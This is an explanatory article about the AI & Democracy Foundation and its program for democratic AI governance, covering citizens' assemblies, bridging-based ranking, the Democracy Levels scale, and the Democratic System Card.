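# The AI &amp; Democracy Foundation and its program for democratic AI governance

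## What the foundation is and the ideas it grew from

The AI & Democracy Foundation (AIDF) is a small California nonprofit that works on who should make the big decisions about artificial intelligence, and how. It wants AI companies, governments and international bodies to put some of those decisions to groups of ordinary people. Organizers would pick the members by lottery, pay them, brief them and give them time to debate a question before they answer it. Aviv Ovadya, who trained as a computer scientist and spent years working on the political effects of social media, founded and runs the organization.

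The AI & Democracy Foundation states on its *About* page that its mission is to ensure that trustworthy democratic processes exist, and have real power, when decisions that affect society at large arise. The foundation argues that AI is advancing fast enough that politicians and companies need to act quickly. But acting in the public interest would often mean giving up power, or the chance to gain it, and they have little incentive to do so.

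The foundation's work has three parts. *Strategy* means looking for gaps in what democracies can currently do and advising funders and researchers on filling them. This part includes the Democracy Levels, the foundation's scale for how much decision-making power an authority has handed over. *Capacity-building* means improving the supply of good processes, for example by helping organizations get access to deliberation software and by running the DelibTech Network, a professional network, with the nonprofit DemocracyNext. *Adoption* means creating demand so that companies and governments use such processes. The foundation mostly leaves running deliberations to others, whom it finds and connects to whoever has a decision to make.

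### Origins, people and money

Ovadya earned two computer science degrees at MIT and held product jobs in the technology industry before turning full-time to technology's effects on society. An early Tech Policy Press biography lists him as a former chief technologist of the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and the founder of the Thoughtful Technology Project. The foundation's legal name comes from that project. It is a California charity called Thoughtful Tech Project Inc, which operates as the "AI & Democracy Foundation".

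The idea for the foundation dates from 2023 and the working organization from 2024, but the charity is older. Its 2024 tax return, republished on the nonprofit filings site Siviq, dates it to 2018. (Impala, a similar site, gives 2020.) The charity received no gifts in the four years before 2024 and began that year with $9,500 in the bank. The Journal of Democracy called Ovadya "a founder" of the foundation in October 2023, but his biography at The Conversation still described it as "soon to be launched" in April 2024. The Org, a site of professional profiles, lists him as chief executive from March 2024. Ovadya announced the launch in a newsletter post titled "Founding the AI & Democracy Foundation — and hiring!", which the directory Reletter lists after his October 2023 essay. The phrase "a founder" leaves open whether there were others, but the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of such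 projects, lists only Ovadya, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls him the founder.

According to the same tax return, the foundation took in $1,030,705 in 2024. Gifts made up $990,972 of that, and investment income made up most of the rest. Another $15,000 came from services, including $10,000 for work on collective dialogue, an online process in which many people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. The foundation spent $207,181, including about $83,000 on Ovadya's pay, and had $833,024 left at the end of the year. Impala attributes the gifts to a single funder, Legacy Global Programs. The public version of the return omits donors' names, so Impala is the only source for this.

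Two later funders are better documented. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $195,000 in general support for the foundation from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The recommendation came entirely from evaluators on the "fairness" track, one of three in the round. The fund had awarded the foundation an early grant of $110,000 before the round ended, and it warns that some of its recommendations may never become final. The British government research agency ARIA lists Ovadya's team among six that it funds to connect technical safety work with social values. These six teams are a small part of ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* program.

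The foundation reported two employees in 2024. By April 2026 its website listed eleven people and three senior openings, so the 2024 budget is a poor guide to its present size. The board members are Ovadya, Robin Whitmore, Evan Shapiro and Alex Feerst. The foundation credits its team "collectively" with designing or leading more than thirty intensive deliberations and with co-writing the UN handbook on citizens' assemblies. This record combines the team members' careers, and because the foundation is young, much of the work probably predates it.

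### How a representative deliberation works

The central method is representative deliberation, in which a randomly selected group that mirrors a population learns about an issue, discusses it, and makes a decision or recommendation. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and deliberative polls are all forms of it. They can last from a few hours to months and take place in person or online.

The process starts with the remit, which is the question the group must settle and any limits on the form of its answer. The foundation's *Frequently asked questions* describes several ways to arrive at one. The organization that commissions the process can set it, or a rule can trigger it, for example whenever a certain type of decision comes up. An outside body, such as a coalition of civil society groups, can also run a preliminary process to find the problem that most needs an answer. The remit can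 call for a yes or no, a choice among options or candidates, a budget, or open-ended recommendations. Setting it carries a great deal of power, because a panel that may only choose between two ways of building nuclear plants cannot say that it wants none.

The next step is a lottery, known as sortition, which aims to give everyone in the population a roughly equal chance of selection. Chance alone is a bit unreliable for small groups, though. In a hypothetical town where 5% of residents belong to a minority, a random panel of 40 would include nobody from that minority about 13% of the time (0.95 to the 40th power). For a panel of 100, the figure is below 1%. So organizers usually balance the draw by traits such as age, sex and region. They cannot force anyone to come, and people who accept an invitation may differ from those who don't.

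An intense process can take over forty hours, which rules out many people with hourly jobs or small children unless someone covers the cost. The better processes partly address this by paying members and providing childcare and eldercare. They can afford to because the group is small, usually forty to eight hundred people according to Ovadya's *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023).

Members then read briefing material and hear from experts and from stakeholders, the groups with a direct interest in the outcome. They can question the experts, which matters because a briefing can bias a panel as easily as a remit can. After that, they talk in structured sessions, where facilitators try to get the group past first reactions and find out what people would accept and why. Finally, the group settles on its answer. Whether anyone has to act on it depends on what the commissioning body promised beforehand.

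A panel of a hundred people has no obvious authority over the millions who were not invited. The political theorist Cristina Lafont argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that if the panel changes its mind by deliberating and the public does not, following the panel requires blind deference from the public. Ovadya's answer is what he calls parascaling. The organizers use mass media to show the panel's work as it happens, so that viewers see people like themselves learn about the issue and reach conclusions that may have looked odd at the start. They also collect public comments and pass them to the panel. This is a reasonable answer if people watch, but it is not obvious that they would for a technical question about AI policy.

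### Why not elections, referendums or experts?

The foundation wants representative deliberation to complement existing institutions, and it gives a different reason for each one it compares.

Elected politicians have to think about donors, a party base and the next election, while people who serve once by lottery do not. The drawback, which the foundation says less about, is that voters can't remove a panel that decides badly, as they could a politician, because it has already disbanded.

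In a referendum everyone gets a say, but many busy voters have to go on gut instinct. Panel members have paid time to study the question. The foundation believes this also makes them harder to manipulate, including with AI-generated advertising, than voters in most other democratic processes. In 2023 Ovadya wrote only that it would "perhaps" do so, and neither he nor the foundation offers a measurement. Panel members could be easier or harder to manipulate, because organizers can shield a hundred people far better than an electorate, but anyone who gets through needs to persuade only fifty-one of them.

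The foundation argues against leaving everything to experts. Predicting the effects of a government rule is a technical task, but deciding how to share its benefits and burdens is a matter of values, over which expertise in machine learning confers no special authority. The foundation admits that the two cannot be fully separated. It cites processes run by Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body, as evidence that lay panels can cope with technical subjects. It also argues that when stakeholders negotiate, someone has to decide how much each voice counts, and that a representative panel has a better claim to neutrality in doing so than any of the parties.

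For AI, though, the main argument is about conflicts of interest. Some decisions could help a chief executive or a head of government escape the checks on their power. Others require a sacrifice that no single company or country wants to make first. The foundation thinks that current power holders are the wrong people to make these decisions, however capable they are. One can accept that and still doubt the lottery, but a panel's wisdom should then be judged against that of someone with a stake in the answer.

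### Platform democracy

Ovadya focused first on social media. In 2021 he published *Towards Platform Democracy: Policymaking Beyond Corporate CEOs and Partisan Pressure* through the Belfer Center. Companies such as Meta and Google write rules that shape what billions of people do and see, though nobody elected them. The usual remedy is for governments to take over, but politicians, and autocrats even more so, have an interest in what people can say about them. Ovadya later said that most people thought this dilemma was unsolvable.

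He proposed that the company put the contested policy question to a representative group of the people it affects, who would deliberate in a process run by an independent organization. Suppose a platform has to decide whether to remove false claims from political advertisements. Ordinarily the chief executive decides after lobbying from every side, and whichever party dislikes the result calls it biased. Under platform democracy, a panel of users would hear from campaigns, fact-checkers and free-speech lawyers, and then write the rule. The panel is meant to find what users would conclude after looking into the question, whereas a user survey or focus group records what they already think. The company also gets a rule it can defend without having to defend its own political judgment.

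Ovadya acknowledged in his newsletter that people often asked how such panels would fit with existing institutions, and he published an answer he had first drafted in March 2023. A more serious complaint is that the company stays in charge, because it picks which questions to hand over, pays for the process, and can shelve the result. Ovadya concedes much of this. He calls it "deeply problematic" that for-profit corporations hold so much power, and he described Meta's early pilots as far from perfect, including in their democratic credentials. But he argues that governments have bad incentives too, so limiting their power over platforms has some benefit, and that a panel at arm's length is better than a chief executive deciding alone.

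Having an independent organizer determines who runs the process, but not who decides whether it happens. For example, Ovadya worked with Twitter to set up a pilot, but it stalled after the company changed hands in 2022.

### Bridging

A panel can write a platform's rules, but it cannot look at every post as ranking software does. For years, the main platforms ranked posts largely by engagement, such as clicks, comments and shares. Posts that make one group furious at another tend to do well on that measure. Ovadya's 2022 paper on bridging-based ranking proposed that the software instead favor posts that win approval across groups that usually disagree. In *Bridging Systems* (2023), he and Luke Thorburn, who now works at the foundation, extended the idea from social media feeds to online tools that collect opinions and to discussions with human facilitators.

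The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers for a platform where group 1 makes up 70% of users and group 2 makes up 30%. It lists each group's approval of three posts, the average over all users, and the lower of the two groups' approval rates.

| Post | Group 1 approval | Group 2 approval | Average over all users | Lower group's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 66% | 10% |
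| B | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 34% | 10% |

Post A has the highest average approval (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66). Post B ranks first if each post is scored by the lower of its two groups' approval rates, 55 to 10. There are other ways to score bridging. Polis, an online tool for finding shared opinions, multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, which would give post B about 0.30 and the other two posts 0.09 each. Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) for adding corrections to posts, generally shows a note only if raters who tend to disagree with one another find it helpful. Both systems infer the groups from people's past votes, so users don't have to say which group they belong to.

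The main objection to bridging is that it rewards blandness and buries uncomfortable truths. Post C could be a minority's report of mistreatment that the majority would rather not hear about, and it scores 10, far below a post that everyone mildly likes. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that the goal is trust and understanding across a divide, which leaves room for productive conflict. A second reply, based on the table, is that ranking by average approval also buries post C and puts the majority's own partisan post 32 points above it, while the two tie under the bridging rule. Bridging therefore removes the majority's advantage, but a platform that wanted the minority's complaint heard would need another rule alongside it.

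### From platforms to AI

Ovadya combined these ideas in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, published in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. He saw AI heading toward one of two bad outcomes. Either a few companies or authoritarian states would control extremely powerful systems, or everyone would have unrestricted access to them and somebody would do irreversible harm. He argued that avoiding both requires democratic institutions that can act faster and across borders, and he pointed to four shifts already under way that might produce them.

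The first is representative deliberation, which by Ovadya's count governments had already used hundreds of times. The second is AI augmentation, which uses AI to make deliberation cheaper and larger. Translation software lets a panel work in many languages. Tools such as Polis and Remesh identify points of agreement among thousands of participants, which is closely related to bridging. Language models can draft statements that a divided group might accept, and could do some of the work of facilitators, whose cost and training are among the biggest obstacles to running these processes. Ovadya acknowledged reasons for caution about using AI to govern AI, but thought governance might not keep up otherwise.

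Ovadya called the third shift democracy-as-a-service. Specialist organizations such as newDemocracy in Australia, where he is a research fellow, run deliberations for governments and build up skills that a government convening its first assembly would lack. Companies can also commission a process from these organizations instead of running it themselves. The fourth shift is platform democracy, which by then had been joined by a related idea, "AI democracy". Meta had held a deliberation across 32 countries, and OpenAI had set up a grant program for democratic ways of steering AI. Ovadya disclosed that he was an adviser to the OpenAI program.

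Ovadya's ideas about platforms also applied to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as intended. Users can adjust some of a system's behavior, but someone has to choose its default values and firm limits. In 2023, companies mostly made those choices. Ovadya had seen the same problem with platforms, where a private firm chooses values for a vast public and the obvious alternative is a government with its own motives. He suggested that a company, or several together, could convene a deliberation every quarter and use the results to update the written principles for its models.

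The analogy is good, but it fits AI less well in at least one respect. A platform's rules mainly affect its users, whom it can count and contact. A dangerous AI system can hurt people who have never used it, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly, so everyone in the world has a claim to a say. Ovadya accepted this and proposed that the United Nations or a similar body convene global deliberations to complement ordinary diplomacy, limited to issues with significant effects on everyone. He thought even China might take part if it kept control of how the results were broadcast at home, since such panels do not directly threaten its leadership. That control would largely defeat parascaling in China, and the panel would lose much of its claim on people who had not taken part.

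None of this could happen quickly with the organizations and tools of 2023, so Ovadya ended by discussing funding. He was exploring a fund to pay for designing and testing new democratic processes. He also wanted AI companies to set money aside in advance for any process that met certain criteria, which would give people a reason to build one. The foundation that opened the following year is not quite the fund he described, and it made no grants in 2024. About $56,000 of its program spending went to activities such as workshops for practitioners and modeling the cost of deliberations, and about $38,000 went to getting AI developers to use them. The foundation now advises other funders on where to give.

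## How to decide how much power to hand over

A company that promises to consult the public could read a panel's recommendations and change nothing, or it could let the panel write a rule that the chief executive has no power to undo. The foundation's Democracy Levels place such arrangements on a scale from L0 to L5. Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) introduced the scale in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, and Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Position: Democratic AI is Possible*, written for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The 2025 paper argues that democratic control is particularly valuable for decisions with systemic effects on society.

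The scale begins with a unilateral authority, a person or body that can make decisions within some domain without a meaningful check. A company's leadership is the usual example, though some regulators qualify too. Ovadya and colleagues divide decision-making into five roles: informing the decision, specifying the options, making the binding choice, initiating the process, and metagovernance, or deciding how decisions get made. With each level, one more role passes from the authority to a democratic system, which consists of democratic processes and the bodies that commission them and carry out the results.

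The running example is a set of rules on persuasion by an AI system. They might cover whether a chatbot may use what it knows about a user's fears to sell a product or win a vote.

| Level | Role that passes to the democratic system | What happens to the persuasion rules |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes them. |
| L1 | Informing | A panel makes recommendations, and the company turns them into rules as it sees fit. |
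| L2 | Specifying options | The panel writes the rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them in a way it fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | Making the decision | The panel's rules take effect, and the company has no veto. |
| L4 | Initiating | Panels update the rules every year, or whenever the company is about to deploy a newly trained model. |
| L5 | Metagovernance | Democratic bodies also control when panels meet and what sets them off. |

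At L1, the company gives up very little power. It chooses what to ask the panel and when, and if the panel recommends that the chatbot never exploit loneliness, company staff decide what counts as exploiting. At L2, the panel has to write text specific enough to use, and that text takes effect unless the company vetoes it. A veto is easier to notice than a failure to follow up on a recommendation.

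At L3, the company may have to follow a rule it dislikes, unless the rule turns out to be technically or legally infeasible. Who judges feasibility therefore matters a lot. If the company's own engineers do, they could declare an expensive rule infeasible, and L3 would in effect become L2. The definition of L3 requires only that the procedure for judging feasibility exist in advance.

At L3, the company also still decides whether to use the process again. It could let a panel set the persuasion rules in a quiet year and set them itself in an election year. L4 removes that choice, so the company needs a standing budget for panels and a release schedule that leaves time for them. At L5, it loses control of the procedure as well. Several bodies chosen by lottery might share the work and check one another. For example, one could set the questions and another answer them. Ovadya and colleagues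 draw a parallel with the British parliament, which monarchs first summoned when they needed support for a decision and which eventually left them with negligible power. Few of those monarchs intended that result, and a company that starts at L1 might also end up giving away more power than it planned.

A level describes one type of decision, so a company can be at several levels at once. It could put the release of new models at L2 and the written specification that guides their training at L4. This makes sense if a release depends on confidential test results while the specification is mostly about values. But a company can also advertise an L4 process for a minor decision while all its important decisions stay at L0.

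The authority can also limit how long a grant of power stays binding. The remit might make the persuasion rules binding for only two years, or only until a model passes a particular benchmark. An expiry date makes a first attempt at L3 less frightening. A benchmark condition needs more care, because a company that chooses the test and trains the model can largely decide when the panel's power ends.

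A robust system at a lower level is preferable to a fragile one at a higher level, according to a summary of the foundation's framework page that Sobieski (2025) wrote for a civic technology mailing list. The foundation has a separate form, the Democratic System Card, for judging how robust a system is.

### Choosing a level

The 2024 version of the framework gave no guidance on when a higher level is worth its costs and risks. The later version adds a Levels Decision Tool, a list of about thirty questions. Arrows show whether a "yes" to each question favors a higher level, a lower one, or either depending on the circumstances.

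The largest group of questions concerns legitimacy. Several factors favor a higher level: trade-offs between values, effects on outsiders, a distrusted authority, conflict between powerful groups, disagreement among the company's own staff, and pressure from politicians or autocrats to act against the public's wishes. Private technical matters and clear existing law favor a lower level. Other questions concern collective intelligence, where a need for diverse perspectives or local knowledge favors a higher level and complex interdependencies favor a lower one.

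The remaining questions are about feasibility. Legal, technical or organizational obstacles are reasons to choose a lower level, and so are emergencies. Ordinary time pressure can favor a lower or a higher level, because an L4 process can specify in advance how to respond to a situation that recurs. Rapid change is a reason not to hand over a decision just once, but a weaker reason not to use a process that repeats. Money for recurring panels matters only at L4 and L5. Being first to hand over a type of decision can earn a company respect and press coverage, but it also brings unknown risks.

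The tool doesn't weight its questions or give a formula for turning answers into a level, so two honest users could disagree by a level or two. Most of the questions favor a higher level, and several concern what the authority stands to gain, such as less criticism or a lower risk of antitrust action. No question directly addresses whether the authority has a personal or financial stake in the outcome. This is a strange omission because conflicts of interest are the foundation's main reason for wanting panels to decide about AI. The closest question is whether others distrust the authority whatever it decides, and a well-liked company with a large conflict of interest could truthfully answer no.

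For the persuasion rules, most of the answers favor a high level. Drawing the line between helping a smoker quit and manipulating a lonely person into a subscription is a question of values. Persuasion at scale can affect elections, so people who never use the system have a stake. Advertisers, campaigns and health services would want different rules, and what counts as manipulation probably varies between cultures. But models change quickly, and the rules would interact with much else in a model's training, which are both reasons for a lower level.

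A one-time L3 decision would soon be out of date, so L4 fits the answers better in the long run. But few companies have the staff or legal arrangements to bind themselves yet. A reasonable path would be to use L2 for the first set of rules, then L3 with a two-year limit, then L4 if both earlier steps went well.

Ovadya and colleagues also describe a hypothetical assembly on the same subject with much less power. A hundred British citizens spend 60 hours, over six full days and four evenings, on the question "How should the UK address the risks of AI persuasion?" The government promises to respond publicly, and policymakers must interpret the recommendations before carrying them out. This assembly is at roughly L1, partly because such a broad question produces a strategy, which nobody can put into effect as written. A panel working at L2 or above needs a narrower question, such as which listed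 techniques a chatbot may use.

### Two real cases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly on a "constitution", a written account of how they should behave. In a 2023 experiment with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, it asked the public for one. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, voted on proposed rules or added their own. The researchers then trained a model on the result and compared it with one trained on the company's own constitution. The law professor Gilad Abiri reports in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the two constitutions overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well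 on language and reasoning.

Ovadya and colleagues rate Collective Constitutional AI as arguably a move from L0 to L1, with a few features closer to L2. Members of the public wrote principles and a model learned from them, which most consultations don't achieve. But Anthropic could still ignore the results in the models it sells. It later said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Choosing a single principle this way closely fits the definition of L1. To reach L2, Anthropic would have had to adopt the public's constitution by default and state beforehand how it could amend or reject it. To reach L3, it would have had to give up the power to do so except where a principle proved infeasible.

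In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. Many people inside and outside the company contributed, but Anthropic decided what went in, so the document is at L0 on this scale. Abiri complains that it never mentions the 2023 experiment, and he recasts the 50% overlap as 50% divergence. He is right to criticize the omission, but the 50% divergence is weaker evidence of disagreement than he suggests, because a principle that appears in only one document need not contradict the other.

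Anthropic still asks people what they want. Its *Societal Impacts* page describes a study, published in March 2026, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users talked about their hopes and fears for AI. The company says it acts on such findings. But the participants were users who accepted an invitation, and they made no decisions, so the study is L1 at most.

The appointed members of Meta's Oversight Board review Meta's decisions about individual posts, and Meta has to comply with their rulings. Ovadya and colleagues rate that power at L4 within a very small remit, but put the board's broader policy recommendations at L1. The board can order Meta to restore a post but can only advise it to change the rule that led to the removal, even though that rule may affect millions of other posts. They rate both functions below L1 for representation, because the board wasn't designed to mirror Meta's users.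 Meta's Community Forums on AI did better on representation but had much less power.

### Whether to hand over power at all

Libertarians would let each user choose how an AI system behaves, because a panel's binding rule forces the majority's taste on everyone else. Ovadya and colleagues accept that users should directly make some decisions that have minimal effects on anybody else. The libertarians are right about a chatbot's tone or sense of humor, but persuasion affects other people, because a manipulated voter helps choose a government for those who don't use the app. A panel could also vote away a minority's rights. The reply is that democracy also requires rights and the rule of law, and that moving decisions out of unilateral control is necessary but not always sufficient. This is correct, so a high level alone does not show that an arrangement is just.

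A stronger challenge comes from people who think only public institutions should have this authority. Abiri argues that a company can be transparent about its principles without gaining any right to impose them. His best example is from February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The constitution played no part because it did not cover military models, and Abiri concludes that such questions should not depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive.

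The AI & Democracy Foundation agrees with much of this. It calls governments "natural homes" for deliberation about AI, and the levels apply to regulators as well as companies. It disagrees with the word "only", because officials have interests of their own. The Pentagon dispute supports both sides, since the public institution was the one demanding fewer limits. Abiri is right about who should have the last word, because no company panel could settle the rules of war. But he gives no reason for companies to keep deciding alone until legislatures act, and his own proposal has the public help draft AI constitutions, which is close to what Ovadya wants.

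*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic and calls it "simply delusional" to expect existing democratic institutions to restrain the power of large technology companies. If that were right, a panel that a company pays for would be even less likely to restrain that company. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the claim, though it is a poor example of democratic oversight.

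Shareholders may object that managers have no right to give away control of the product. The AI & Democracy Foundation describes deliberation as a complement to decisions by chief executives, boards and shareholders. The decision tool lists ways deliberation could help the company, including less criticism, lower regulatory risk and an appeal to staff who care about the public benefit. This is persuasive at L1 and L2, where the company can still refuse, but less so at L3 and above, where a panel could ban something profitable. Ovadya and colleagues mention Australian water utilities that use citizens' juries for long-term business plans, but the state owns those utilities, so they have no private investors to satisfy.

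A company's voluntary restraint may not last either. As Abiri points out, OpenAI's chief executive called advertising a last resort in 2024, and the company announced personalized ads in January 2026. A company with advertising revenue has an interest in lenient persuasion rules. The objection is therefore right about what companies will do unless someone makes them do otherwise, but it fails as a moral argument because shareholders have no special claim to profit from harm to outsiders. The foundation hopes to help AI companies develop "irrevocable governance commitments" under which high-stakes decisions would automatically trigger public participation.

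Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, object to the delay. A company can partly meet this objection by using the decision tool to design a process around its deadlines and running it before a decision becomes urgent. Deliberation can also speed up decisions where conflict between powerful groups has stalled them. For standing rules on persuasion, the delay could be close to zero, since the old rules can apply while a panel revises them. Competition is a harder problem. A company that accepts a costly L3 rule on its own may lose customers to one that does not, and better processes don't prevent that. The accelerationists have a point there, but it is much weaker against a law or joint commitment that also binds the company's rivals.

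### Which questions suit a panel

The foundation replies most clearly to the objection that AI is too technical for lay people. It distinguishes technical questions from questions of values. Ovadya and colleagues would leave technical decisions to experts, but they point out that even choosing which data to collect or what goal to give a system can depend on values. Among the foundation's sample questions, "How should we proceed, given conflicting preferences?" is one a panel can answer, while "What will happen if we do [intervention]?" is one for experts. For persuasion, researchers can measure how often a chatbot changes people's minds, and a panel can decide how much of that is acceptable and for what purposes.

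A single decision often involves both kinds of question. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) looked for choices that the public could share in at each stage of building an AI system. The first is whether to build the system at all. Later ones include how to collect data and how to trade accuracy against safety, fairness and cost. The researchers concede that the details of a model's architecture are usually too specialized for the public. But architecture affects how explainable a system is and how much energy it uses, and people can have views on those properties without knowing how to achieve them.

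This gives whoever sorts the questions a lot of power, since a company could label any awkward question as technical. Bachmann and colleagues see a similar danger in deciding how much weight to give each group's preferences at each stage. They want a democratic body with expert advisers to set the weights, so that technical arguments cannot override the public's input. In the foundation's terms, this is metagovernance, which companies hand over only at L5. At every lower level, the company can draw the line between technical and value questions in its own favor, at least when it first defines the domain.

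Citizens' assemblies are a poor fit for some tasks, even when the public has a large stake in them. In the August 2026 essay *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue supports assemblies but would not have them diagnose technical incidents, because that work needs speed and specialized knowledge, and sharing the details with a panel could itself create risks. Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to setting values beforehand and to reviewing afterward whether institutions acted legitimately. In an emergency, officials would act quickly within limits that an assembly had helped to set.

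Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot has been pushing users toward one candidate the week before an election. Engineers would find the cause. They could switch off political conversations at once if an earlier panel had authorized that, perhaps for no more than ten days. A later panel would review whether the company stayed within those limits. This division of labor is convincing, and it fits L4 well because the incident could trigger the review. The panel would depend on the company most during the review, because the company would hold nearly all the records of what went wrong.

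## How to judge a process and improve it

If the panel that writes a company's persuasion rules hears from only one expert, who works for an advertiser, its rules will probably be bad. That does little harm at L1, where company staff can ignore the recommendations, but at L3 the company has to train its model on them. Ovadya and colleagues therefore warn against blindly moving up the levels with a process that leaves members uninformed, misses part of the population or cannot withstand manipulation. The authority would bind itself to a poor decision, and the backlash could discredit the next attempt.

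They also advise comparing a process with the status quo instead of an ideal. Even a mediocre panel may make better decisions than a chief executive with a stake in the outcome. But a chief executive can withdraw a bad rule the next day, while a panel's binding rule stays in force until it expires or a new panel meets. A panel with binding power should therefore be clearly better than the person it replaces, or have a quick way to correct its mistakes.

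### The Democratic System Card

The Democratic System Card is a form for recording how good a democratic system is. Ovadya and colleagues compare it to model cards, in which AI developers describe what a model can do and where it fails. A full card has three parts: a description of how the system handles each of thirteen dimensions, an assessment of each dimension based on guiding questions, and an evaluation of the highest level of power an authority could safely give the system in a particular context.

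The dimensions fall into three groups: process quality, which depends mostly on whoever organizes the deliberation; delegation, which depends mostly on the authority; and trust, which depends mostly on conditions outside both. Keeping the organizer's work separate from the company's helps prevent fraud and lets improvements made for one client reach the next. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how a panel on persuasion rules could fall short.

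| Dimension | What the card asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Process quality** | | |
| Representation | Do the people who propose and decide resemble the population? | Most night-shift workers decline the invitation. |
| Informedness | Does critical information reach the decision, including from the people most affected? | Members never hear from anyone whom a chatbot has manipulated. |
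| Deliberation | Do members have the time and support to get past first reactions? | They vote after one evening. |
| Substantiveness | Does the decision address the problem, and can someone carry it out? | The rule reads "chatbots should be ethical". |
| Robustness | Does the process survive low turnout, manipulation and false claims of manipulation? | An advertiser secretly coaches several members. |
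| Legibility | Can outsiders find, understand and check what happened and why? | The organizer publishes the rules without reasons. |
| **Delegation** | | |
| Integration | Does the authority supply context and build the results into its work? | The rules arrive after training has finished. |
| Ability to bind | Can the authority tie itself to the result, technically and legally? | The board can cancel the arrangement at any time. |
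| Commitment | Has the authority promised to act, internally, privately or publicly? | The only promise is in a private email. |
| **Trust** | | |
| Awareness | Does the public know about the process and how to get involved? | Users first hear of the panel when the chatbot changes. |
| Participation | Are people willing and able to take part, and does the pay suffice? | The fee doesn't cover a lost shift. |
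| Accountability | Can outside bodies hold the authority to its promises? | The only monitor works for the company. |
| Buy-in | Do the public and powerful stakeholders accept the process and the decision? | One side's campaigners boycott the hearings. |

### A card for the Habermas Machine

Ovadya and colleagues partly filled in a card for a real system, the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground. Each participant writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Participants then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it.

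The card covers only process quality, because the tool on its own has no authority behind it and no public that must accept its results.

| Dimension | The Habermas Machine |
|---|---|
| Representation | It plays no part in choosing participants, and people without a device or a good connection may drop out. |
| Informedness | It supplies no information, so participants learn only from one another's views. |
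| Deliberation | Rounds of criticism push people past their first opinions, but they never talk to one another directly. |
| Substantiveness | The statements can be fairly detailed, but nobody can put them into effect as written. |
| Robustness | Testing is incomplete, and someone who states an extreme opinion might pull the result their way. |
| Legibility | The steps and the final statement are easy to follow, but outsiders cannot easily audit the models. |

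Substantiveness limits this system to L1. An organizer could fix the first two weaknesses by adding a lottery and a briefing. But L2 requires text that takes effect by default, and someone would still have to turn the group's statement into a rule. If a later version could write usable rules, robustness would probably become the limit, because people have much more reason to misstate their opinions when the result binds a company than in an experiment where nothing is at stake.

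The card does not provide that verdict. Neither of the paper's two example cards includes a level, and the blank form has no field for one. The card also has no agreed thresholds or weights. Ovadya and colleagues describe finding the "bottlenecks" in a system, which suggests that its worst dimension sets the limit, but a strong outside watchdog could partly make up for poor legibility. Their hypothetical British assembly on AI persuasion does well on deliberation because of its length and independent facilitators, but badly on awareness because few people outside the assembly know much about it. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether this low awareness rules out L2.

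They could even disagree about the law. In the paper's version of the British card, Parliament could in theory make the assembly's decisions binding. In the version that accompanies the editable *Democratic System Card Template*, the government cannot legally bind members of Parliament. Both statements can be true, because the government is not Parliament, but the first means the process could still reach L3, while the second seems to rule that out. The foundation also suggests letting a language model write a first draft of a card from background material. If the organizer supplies that material, the draft is likely to reflect the organizer's good opinion of the process, so someone independent needs to check it.

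Measurements would help in judging a process. Metagov, a research group that studies self-governance on the internet, hosted an attempt to adapt the Deliberative Reason Index for Polis. The index scores a discussion by how well participants' policy preferences fit their stated values, whether or not they agree with one another. Metagov (2025) reported that the group's early tests on public Polis data ran into a problem because Polis does not distinguish values from policy preferences. Metagov's *Project Update* (2026) lists the project as paused.

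### From weaknesses to a list of work

The foundation's Democratic Capabilities Gap Map lists what would have to exist for a process to do well on each of the card's dimensions. It covers missing capabilities, open research questions and gaps in the available products. The foundation's description, reproduced in The Living Library's *The Democratic Capabilities Gap Map*, says that the current version concentrates on representative deliberation and should help people decide what to research, fund, build and apply. The foundation says in *Why focus on deliberative processes?* that it chose this focus because the promise of these processes "outpaces current practice".

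The example cards show how a weakness in a process can suggest a product to build and a question to research. In the British assembly, members have limited time to explore scenarios or forecast the effects of a rule, which is a weakness in informedness. A useful product would let members change a draft rule during a session and see the likely effects. Before anyone relied on it, researchers would need to find out whether such forecasts improve members' judgment or just make them defer to the software.

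The same card records a robustness problem. Organizers balance the lottery using self-reported traits, so someone could lie to improve their chance of a seat. The research question is how many false reports would skew a panel, and the product would be a way to verify traits without collecting sensitive records. Another gap is that the Habermas Machine produces a single statement even when the group is unsure or split. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that showing a range of possible statements might handle uncertainty better.

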